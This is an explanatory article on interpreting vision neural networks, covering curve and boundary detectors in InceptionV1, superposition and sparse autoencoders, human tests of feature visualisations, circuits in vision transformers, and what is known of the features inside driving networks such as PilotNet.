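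Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each one. The categories were clear curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's angle, and patches without a curve. Strong responses were rare, so the sample included equal numbers of patches from each range of response strength. The categories corresponded well to response strength.

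Many patches that produced a weak response had no obvious curve. The researchers made images showing what the earlier units contributed, as they had for the clocks, and found faint curves in many of these patches. They suggested that the unit was better than a person at detecting them. That is possible, particularly since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves after looking at so many. But the contribution images come from the network being tested, so they are weaker evidence than a second person's independent labels would be.

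The researchers then estimated how much of the unit's total output came from curves. They multiplied each response by how often it occurred and added up the results:

share from curves = Σ over curves (frequency × response) / Σ over all patches (frequency × response)

Suppose a unit responds at 110 places. At 100 of them its response is 10, and 20 of those contain curves. At the other ten its response is 200, and all ten contain curves. Curves then account for 30 of the 110 responses (27%), but for 2,200 of the total output of 3,000 (73%).

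For 3b:379, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total output. This measure gives strong responses more weight, which makes sense because they have more effect on later layers. The other 45% came from patches that Cammarata hadn't put in either category. The researchers attribute this to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit, but the unit may also respond to something else.

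The unit also responded weakly or not at all to most of the patches that Cammarata had labelled as curves. The group thinks labelling errors are part of the reason, because strong responses are so rare that mislabelling even a small share of the many other patches as curves would produce many apparent misses. They therefore didn't calculate precision and recall, the two proportions used to calculate the boundary score.

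Artificial images gave clearer results. Some simple drawings of curves raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect, and the response grew as the researchers rounded a corner into an arc. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one unit's response faded as the next unit's rose.

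The ten units leave gaps at some angles. Other units that respond to two angles at once partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found additional curve detectors that don't correspond to single units.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the unit's response by several standard deviations. Even second-layer edge units have this problem. The term "curve detector" therefore describes well what excites the unit in general, but an engineer can't use it to predict the response to every curve. If a driving network had units like this, its response to a wheel arch might change abruptly between two frames that look the same to a person.

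It is also unclear why curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. They might have learned this from the spokes of wheels or the marks on clock faces, or it might be a side effect of how the network computes curves.

Sometimes it isn't clear what to call a unit. Unit 406 in the next layer looked like a detector for upward curves, but it also responded to two other angles for no obvious reason. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers decided it was better to think of it as a detector for tilted circles.

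### Predictions, interventions and a handmade network

These tests are mostly predictions about new images, but the group also made one about a new network. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how InceptionV1 contains many rotated copies of the same detector, connected by rotated copies of the same weights. The group built a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half of its units to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. If the detectors they had found in InceptionV1 were real, this network should learn similar ones.

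The new network developed the predicted detectors, even though it was very bad at naming objects because the researchers hadn't tuned it. Its fifth layer had detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. The design guaranteed that detectors would come in rotated copies, but not that any of them would detect boundaries. However, the new network had a similar design to the first and also learned from ImageNet, and the same people who predicted that the detectors would be similar judged whether they were.

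The group also tested some of its descriptions by intervening in the network. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that faced right, as the unit's description implied it would. This result supports the group's methods in general, but it isn't evidence about unit 345.

Reconstruction was the most demanding test, and the group began it with the connections between curve detectors in neighbouring layers. When an earlier and a later curve detector have similar angles, the 5 × 5 grid of weights between them contains positive values in the shape of the curve, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve appear one after another along that path. When the angles are opposite, the values along the path are negative. Line detectors in earlier layers also contribute. The ten curve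 detectors are rotated versions of each other, so the same description applies to all of them.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used these ideas in *Curve Circuits* to build a network without any training. A short Python program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, from edge filters up to curve detectors. The handmade units' responses to drawn curves were close to those of the trained units over a range of radii and angles.

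This is a much stronger test than Lindeberg and colleagues' substitution in ConvNeXt, because the researchers had to know what each layer contributes. But agreement on simple drawings doesn't guarantee agreement on photographs. Neel Nanda, a researcher who specialises in language models, writes in *200 COP in MI* that the circuit has about 50,000 weights and that inserting the handmade units into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" restored its original performance. Nanda gives no before-and-after scores, and lists as an open problem a version that handles colour, which is one of the cues unit 345 uses.

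The handmade network only goes as far as detecting curves and has no version of unit 345. Researchers can say which kinds of evidence that unit combines and how the texture evidence arises, but they haven't shown that this description is enough to rebuild it. The smaller weights they ignored might matter in unusual scenes. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many small weights whose role they don't understand.

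### How far the findings extend

The catalogue of the first five layers covers 1,056 units. Some families of units have whole articles about them, but the researchers spent only a few minutes on many units. They invented the families as they went along and were confident about only some of them. Many units in mixed3b don't fit any family, including some that respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things.

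Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of the units in the early layers. Some of the others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The group also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the networks whose weights they examined, these detectors again combined a high-frequency and a low-frequency component. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects also had a few likely examples.

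They also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in VGG19. Xie and Tu built the boundary detector HED from a slightly shallower version of that network, so HED may have started with similar units, though its training on human-drawn outlines could have changed them.

In *Zoom In*, the group called its evidence from other networks anecdotal because it had not compared them systematically. A systematic comparison would take a lot of work, since the researchers had expected to understand the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in a week and spent months on them.

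## How much such tracing leaves unexplained

The Circuits group studied InceptionV1 one unit at a time, which works best when each unit responds to one kind of thing, but many units don't. In mixed3b, the layer with the boundary detectors, unit 359 responds to curves at two very different angles. Unit 44 in the second layer didn't fit any of the group's categories. When a circuit runs through polysemantic units like these, an engineer can't tell which of the things they respond to matters for the next layer. Gorton describes such units as a significant barrier to the original project.

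The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. If this is right, the features may make sense, but the researchers were looking for them in individual units instead of combinations of units.

### Three features in two units

Two units, A and B, are enough to keep track of three things. Suppose a wheel raises A's response by 1, leaves raise B's response by 1, and the dark strip under a vehicle raises both by 1. Units in the next layer can recover each feature with a small sum and a ReLU:

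| In the image | A | B | Wheel: max(0, A − B) | Leaves: max(0, B − A) | Strip: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and strip | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel and leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only one of the three features (wheel, strip or leaves) is present, every reading is correct. When a wheel and a strip appear together, the reading for the strip is twice what it should be. The error is worse when a wheel appears next to a hedge, because A and B then respond exactly as they do to a strip. The next layer therefore misses the wheel and the leaves and detects a strip that isn't there. These errors are called interference.

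Training can still produce this arrangement if wheels rarely appear next to leaves, because the third feature lowers the loss on many images and the interference raises it on only a few. An engineer who studied A alone would find that it responds to wheels and to shadows under cars, and might label it a vehicle detector. A real layer has hundreds of units, and the number of features it can store with only slight interference grows very quickly with the number of units.

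### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the responses of all the units at one position in the image and approximates them as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of responses and b is a constant list. Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, meaning how much the feature raises each unit, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, which is never negative. There are usually several times as many features as units. Training sets the directions by minimising

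loss = (sum of squared errors in x) + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the responses. The second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the example, the autoencoder could represent A = B = 1 as a strip or as a wheel plus leaves, and either would reproduce the responses exactly. The strip's direction has length √2, so its penalty is 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for the wheel and leaves. The autoencoder therefore produces the strip, which is wrong when the car is parked beside a hedge, and it can't recover the information that the two units have lost.

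The penalty also makes every feature look weaker than it is. For a single feature of length 1, true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Features weaker than λ/2 disappear. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) mentions this suppression of weak features as a drawback of early autoencoders. It could matter for object boundaries, since a pale lorry against a hazy sky gives only weak evidence of its boundary. The newer top-k autoencoder has no penalty. It keeps only the k strongest features at each position, so it also loses a faint feature whenever k others are stronger.

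### What autoencoders found in InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers that the Circuits group had catalogued, using 5 billion sets of responses to ImageNet photographs. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters, where most of the known curve detectors are. This autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch has units.

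Some of its features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles that no single unit covers. Gorton confirmed this using the same kind of drawn curves as the Circuits group. The additional detectors were already in the network, but nobody could have found them by looking at one unit at a time.

The autoencoders also split some mixed units into cleaner parts. Unit 44 contributes to features for gradual changes in brightness, colour contrasts and complex Gabor-like patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to object boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle. This distinction is useful to an engineer because a car needs the general detector far more than the fur detector.

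Unit 359, the double-curve detector, split less neatly, into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits the superposition explanation, but also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

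Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how common they are. A later experiment in the same paper examined all the branches of mixed3b together and showed that the shortcut had hidden some features. For some curve detectors, up to about 80% of the feature lay in the 5 × 5 branch, but many other features seemed to be spread across branches.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders covered whole layers and kept the 32 strongest features at each position. In mixed4d, colour features were largely in a branch with 1 × 1 filters, while animal-part features had about 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Studying only that branch would reveal about half of each of these animal features. Bozoukov also traced a path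 from features for animals facing left or right, through a feature for animal faces, to features for white fur and dogs' legs. The paper gives examples rather than a full catalogue.

It is hard to measure whether autoencoder features are cleaner than units. One common score measures how similar the images that most excite a feature are to each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared this score with people's judgements on 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more uniform, and the two agreed 79% of the time. But another network computes the similarity, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score depends strongly on which network is used. Some networks place all images close together, which inflates the scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of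 Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also points out a lack of tests on complex images where researchers already know the right answer.

### Can people predict what a unit does?

Much of the work on InceptionV1 relied on feature visualisations, artificial images that make a unit respond strongly. For years, nobody had measured how much people learn from them about units in the middle of a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people visualisations for a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two photographs strongly excited that unit.

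Participants shown visualisations of a unit were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 92% when they instead saw real photographs that excited the unit, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. People who worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and units that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

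Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that its main advantage is separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that excited a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

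People were right 60% of the time without any reference images, probably because covering the main object is often what matters. Visualisations and ordinary photographs each raised this to about 67%. The visualisations gave people no measurable advantage over photographs in working out what caused a response, which an engineer asking about wheels and shadows needs to know.

### Are better networks easier to understand?

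Larger networks have more units, so they might need less superposition. More accurate networks might also rely on features closer to those people use. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested both ideas on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. One comparison was between training on 1 million images and on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, in the same kind of test Borowski and colleagues used.

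With real photographs as a guide, people scored about 80% for each of the nine networks. The networks' accuracy at naming objects ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest network.

These scores came from the easiest version of the test, which used photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's response. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it was close to guessing. Most of a unit's responses in a car's network would fall in this less extreme range. People can often recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but that tells them much less about how it responds to an ordinary street.

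The main objection to these experiments is that they test single units. If features were spread over several units, people would do badly in the experiments even if those features were easy to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed one feature per unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that testing single units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

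Cost is another obstacle. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic measure that correlates well with people's results. It could make such tests routine, but it measures only whether people could interpret a unit and doesn't supply the interpretation.

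### Visualisations that mislead

A feature visualisation can also be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that makes a unit respond to one thing in photographs while its visualisation shows another. It starts from a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images. The new unit computes, in simplified form,

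A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the optimised image shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make its visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly the same visualisation without changing its accuracy. An inspector could not trust the visualisations of a network that a manufacturer had altered in this way.

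The Circuits group studied an unaltered InceptionV1, so a second experiment is more relevant to their work. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for units in the last layer of the normal network, where each unit stands for one kind of object. They then compared how the network processed a visualisation of a cat, for example, with how it processed photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its responses to the two were no more similar than its responses to photographs of unrelated objects. They became more similar only in the last third.

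This is strong evidence that visualisations of whole objects don't show how the network recognises those objects in photographs. It is weaker evidence against the work on curves and boundaries, because the experiment didn't test visualisations of units in early layers. The Circuits group also had other evidence for its curve detectors, but much less for its boundary detectors.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any method of this type. If someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, they can guess the midpoint for every other image and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no prediction method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units might both respond most to a picture of a dark strip and least to a blank image, while one responds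 to a lorry on an overcast day at 90% of its maximum and the other at 10%.

The proof is about guarantees and doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did far better than chance when using them. A newer method, *VITAL* (2025), optimises images so that the network processes them more like real photographs, and the 58 participants in its study found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. Geirhos and colleagues themselves consider visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does.

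### Circuits in vision transformers

Most detailed tracing concerns convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to these numbers, both by using attention to bring in information from other patches and by processing each patch separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied top-k autoencoders to the residual streams of three transformers. The researchers examined 200 features per layer, labelling about 6,600. In every layer, both they and 16 people from outside the field judged the features easier to interpret than single units in a blind comparison. One early layer contained curve detectors that together covered all angles. The researchers traced one of these back through simpler curves and lines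 to colour contrasts, much as the Circuits group had done in InceptionV1. This suggests that this way of detecting curves is not unique to convolutional networks.

They also traced a feature that responds to the left side of objects. It combines an error term, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, with several features that respond to positions in the image. Because the error term is unexplained, the tracing explains this feature only in part.

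To measure how much of the network's behaviour a circuit reproduces, the researchers kept the circuit's features and replaced all the others with their typical values. They then calculated what share of the network's score this preserved, in the same way as for a substitute unit, with every feature at its typical value as the baseline. The score is how strongly the network favours the correct category over the average one. These are the average shares over a range of circuit sizes:

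| Circuit made from | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Features clearly work better than units. But a circuit can reproduce the final score without describing the steps correctly, so the researchers also switched off the circuit's features in one layer and measured the effect on its features in later layers. The later features' responses fell by about 54% on average, so much of what drives them comes from outside the circuit. The circuits also leave out attention and the processing within patches. They show which features lead to which, but not how the transformer computes one from another.

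Even so, a partial circuit can be useful. One circuit showed that the supervised transformer used graffiti to recognise freight cars. The researchers found similar features for seven categories and switched them off. The network then became better at telling the real objects from images that showed only the misleading cue, and its overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for important connections instead of features. For each category, they used photographs in which software had removed the object and filled in the background. They went through the transformer's connections one by one, replaced the value each one carried with the value from the altered photograph, and discarded the connection if this made little difference. In a standard transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for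 nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen category.

They had still not explained the network with 10% of its parts. The discarded connections also carried information about the background, and the connections in the circuit aren't labeled with what they carry. The most convincing evidence that the circuits matter comes from an intervention. Large printed words on an image made CLIP name the word instead of the object 39.1% of the time. After Żukowska and colleagues suppressed activity along the circuits that carried this effect, the rate fell to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

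### Does the circuit stay the same when the photographs change?

Researchers find a circuit from a set of example photographs, and a different set can give a different circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search with other photographs of the same category, the overlap between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8. The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For example, two circuits with 100 connections each and 80 in common have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.

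They think this is because the network has several partly overlapping ways of recognising the same thing, and suggest looking for a range of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. That may be right, but it makes the engineer's job harder. If one circuit relies on the wheels and another on the strip of shadow, describing either one could give a correct but incomplete account of how the network finds lorries.

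Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take the opposite approach and keep only the parts that stay the same. Their software runs an existing search 1,000 times, each time leaving out every photograph with a probability of 0.6. It keeps a unit only if it is sufficiently certain that the unit would appear in more than 95% of such runs. The resulting circuit comes with a guarantee that it won't change if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r photographs, where

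r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of leaving out a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one photograph. Larger sets of examples allow stronger guarantees, which covered up to 59 changes in the tests.

In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the stable circuits contained about a third of the units and recognised their category in 95% of photographs, compared with 83% for circuits from the usual method. The excluded units often responded to things that appear with the object but aren't part of it. For digital watches, these were mostly hands and wrists.

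The full network recognised only 78% of the same photographs. On a collection of especially difficult ones, it scored 7% and the stable circuits scored 94%. The circuits therefore succeed on many photographs where the network fails, so their high scores don't show that they reproduce its behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on photographs of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100%.

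Stability also does not show that a circuit uses the right cues. If nearly every photograph of a lorry includes the strip of shadow, the strip will also appear in nearly every random selection of those photographs, and the units that detect it will be in the stable circuit.

### What share of a network is understood

The answer ranges from most of a network to less than 1% of it, depending on what counts as understanding.

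| Standard | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists think they understand the unit "quite well" | InceptionV1 | About 30% of units |
| People can tell a photograph that strongly excites a unit from one that doesn't | Nine networks | About 80% of answers correct |
| A circuit of labelled or labellable features reproduces the score for a category | Three vision transformers | 82% to 94% of the score |
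| Someone has rebuilt the part by hand | InceptionV1 | Less than 1% of weights |

The first figure is Olah's estimate of 3,000 units out of 10,000. Zimmermann and colleagues count only about 7,000 units in the same network, which would raise the share from 30% to 43%. Either share relies on the judgement of the people who did the work.

The second figure overstates how often people know the answer, because they would get half right by guessing alone. If they either know the answer or guess, a score of 80% means they know it 60% of the time. The figure is also for the easiest photographs, and accuracy is much lower for ordinary ones.

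The third standard measures how much of the output a circuit accounts for, not how much of the network anyone understands. The researchers labelled 200 features in each layer, but one feature in their freight-car circuit is numbered 2,729, so they labelled at most about 7% of the features in its layer. The autoencoders also left up to 15% of the variation in the transformers' activity unexplained.

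The last standard is the strictest. The handmade curve circuit, which rebuilds part of InceptionV1, has about 50,000 weights by Nanda's count, or about 0.7% of the network's roughly 6.8 million parameters. Unit 345, the best-documented boundary detector, isn't in that circuit, so it meets only the first standard.

InceptionV1 is also one of the most thoroughly studied vision networks. For a new network, people shown the photographs that most strongly activate each unit would probably score about 80% on the easy test, as they did for the other nine networks. By the other three standards, none of a new network is understood until someone studies it.

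## What is known of the features inside driving networks

The networks whose features researchers have traced so far identify objects in photographs. Whether anyone needs to search a driving network's units for object boundaries depends on how engineers have divided the driving task.

In a modular system, one part of the software finds the lanes, the free space and the other road users, another predicts how those road users will move, and a third plans a path. Object boundaries are an explicit output of the first part. If a lorry's outline is missing, an engineer can see that in the recorded output without knowing what any unit in the network responds to.

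In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images into a path or a steering command. A lorry's outline may exist only as a learned feature in the middle of the network, or not at all. If the network plans a path through the lorry, the path alone doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the lorry or detected it and still planned a bad path.

Engineers accept this because modules lose information when they pass results to one another. For example, a module that passes on only a box around each vehicle leaves out a lorry's flashing indicator. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that such hand-designed interfaces limit how well a system can drive. But engineers can no longer test each module separately. According to Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) in *Driving the Wrong Way*, engineers instead collect more data and retrain the whole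 network, "guided mainly by best guesses".

### What current systems are made of

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass each other both learned embeddings, which are lists of unlabeled numbers, and explicit objects and road map elements. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A vision-language model handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder produces predictions and paths. Separate software in the car then checks the paths. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same three components.

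An engineer at Waymo could therefore look for the lorry in the list of objects. Waymo doesn't say in its post whether the encoder uses convolutions, attention or both. In Understanding AI's article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov explains only why the encoder has to be fast, giving the example of something appearing from behind a parked car.

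More is public about openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from the company comma.ai. Its vision network used to be an EfficientNet, which is convolutional, but the company replaced it with FastViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention. According to the third-party notes *comma.ai openpilot*, FastViT still has outputs for lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, and a small transformer combines its features over two seconds. The company's release notes, *openpilot 0.10.3*, also mention attention layers in the part that combines features over time.

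In openpilot's standard mode, speed control still depends on the explicit output for the car ahead, while an experimental mode plans speed end to end. *openpilot 0.10* shows that an explicit output can help developers fix faults. Developers found that their filtering had excluded 78% of low-speed frames from this output's training data. After they reduced the excluded share to 52%, detection of stopped cars improved.

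Tesla's driver assistance software once represented lanes explicitly too. Release notes for an old version, copied in the forum thread *FSD beta V10.11*, describe replacing a dense grid of lane points with a transformer that draws each lane point by point. Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end network. According to Teslarati, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described this network's inputs in a talk as billions of "tokens" from cameras, maps and motion data. Transformers take tokens as input, but convolutions can produce them, so his description doesn't establish whether the network uses convolutions to process images.

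NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, outputs a path and a written reason for it, according to NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026). The reason is a second output, so it could mention a lorry's wheels even if the path depended on the lorry's shadow.

In research, convolutions are no longer necessary for good results. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a planner made entirely of transformers that matches or outperforms strong competitors on three benchmarks. At least one current system still uses convolutions alongside attention, but public documents don't establish how much Waymo and Tesla rely on them.

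### PilotNet

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-documented end-to-end driving network, an NVIDIA network later named PilotNet. It is much older and simpler than Alpamayo 1.5, with about 250,000 parameters compared with 10 billion, by NVIDIA's figures.

PilotNet has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values and has no trained weights. Five convolutional layers follow, three with 5 × 5 filters that move two pixels at a time and two with 3 × 3 filters that move one at a time. A unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 61 pixels across, in an input image of 200 by 66 pixels. The last three layers are fully connected, which means every unit receives every value from the layer before. They produce a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. Driving straight gives 0, and a right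 turn with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02.

The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving. Each example paired a camera frame with the driver's steering, expressed as 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The loss was the squared difference between the driver's 1/r and the network's. Because people rarely drift out of their lane, the researchers added shifted and rotated images, paired with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

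On a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in simulation, there was one about every five minutes. By 2020, a later version averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways. Although PilotNet is an end-to-end system, that version also output lane boundaries explicitly, as a modular system does.

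The original network was trained without labelled road edges. When the researchers displayed the responses of its first two convolutional layers to a picture of an unpaved road, the road's outline was clearly visible. The responses to a picture of a forest were mostly noise. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to detect road outlines with steering as its only training signal.

These two pictures are weak evidence for that. A Sobel filter would also respond along the sides of a dirt road and throughout an image of a forest, and second-layer units in PilotNet have receptive fields only 13 pixels wide. The pictures show that the road's edges reach the second layer, but they don't show that the network distinguishes them from the edges of a shadow.

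### Which parts of the image affected the steering

A later experiment provides better evidence. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, made heat maps by projecting the network's activity back to the pixels. In each convolutional layer, their software averages all the grids of responses into one. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the averaged grid to the size of the one before and multiplies the two, position by position:

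mask for layer k = Aₖ × (enlarged mask for layer k + 1)

Here Aₖ is the averaged grid for layer k. After the first layer, the software enlarges the mask once more, to the size of the image.

The map multiplies the layers' average responses, so a place is bright only if every layer responds there. If the average response at a lane line is 0.8 in all five layers, the product is 0.33. If a crack in the road gives 0.8 in the first two layers but 0.1 in the other three, the product is 0.0006, and the crack doesn't show on the map.

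The maps highlighted lane lines, the bases of cars, and grass at the side of the road. They left out a nearly horizontal line at a pedestrian crossing. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge.

To test whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering, the researchers widened these regions by 30 pixels in 200 images. They then shifted only these regions sideways, only the background, or the whole image. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance, and by almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

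This experiment is an intervention, so it shows more than the maps do, but it is rather coarse. If the researchers widened the regions by 30 pixels on each side, even a thin lane line would have become a band about 60 pixels wide, nearly the height of the network's input, and the band would have included a lot of road.

The test also cannot show which property of a region mattered. At the base of a car, for example, the wheels and the strip of shadow shift together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

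Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, NVIDIA's engineers trained PilotNet on the course during unusually rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the fences and banners around the course changed. Retraining with new images fixed both problems. A heat map might have shown beforehand that the network was using the fences, but not whether it depended on their colour, height or position, so the engineers could not have predicted from it which new fences would confuse the network.

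Motzkus and Bernhard list other limits of heat maps for driving networks. A unit may respond to lighting or weather, which have no single location in the image, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. When a certain object is present, some units respond to everything except that object, so the map highlights its surroundings.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

Some heat maps don't depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several popular methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, until no trained weights were left. A map that explains the trained network should change substantially when those weights are replaced.

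The gradient map, the simplest method tested, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop performs the same calculation but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Randomizing the weights changed the gradient maps but not the Guided Backprop maps, even when the whole network was random. In maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values had changed.

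"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a second check, using networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the answers. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop, a method meant to show which pixels influence a network's output, still highlighted most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the unchanged maps resemble the output of an edge detector. They explain why using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an even area, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the value is different. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter's weights are random.

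Some methods could draw a heat map that traces a lorry's outline even for an untrained network, so such a map doesn't prove that the network has found the lorry. This matters especially for an engineer checking a network for boundary detection.

Several later papers dispute how much the checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the test images mostly show one object in the middle. Even a random network may respond most to that object, so a good method could give similar maps for the trained and random networks. They designed tasks in which they knew the right map. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant one for the trained network and both for the random network, so it passed.

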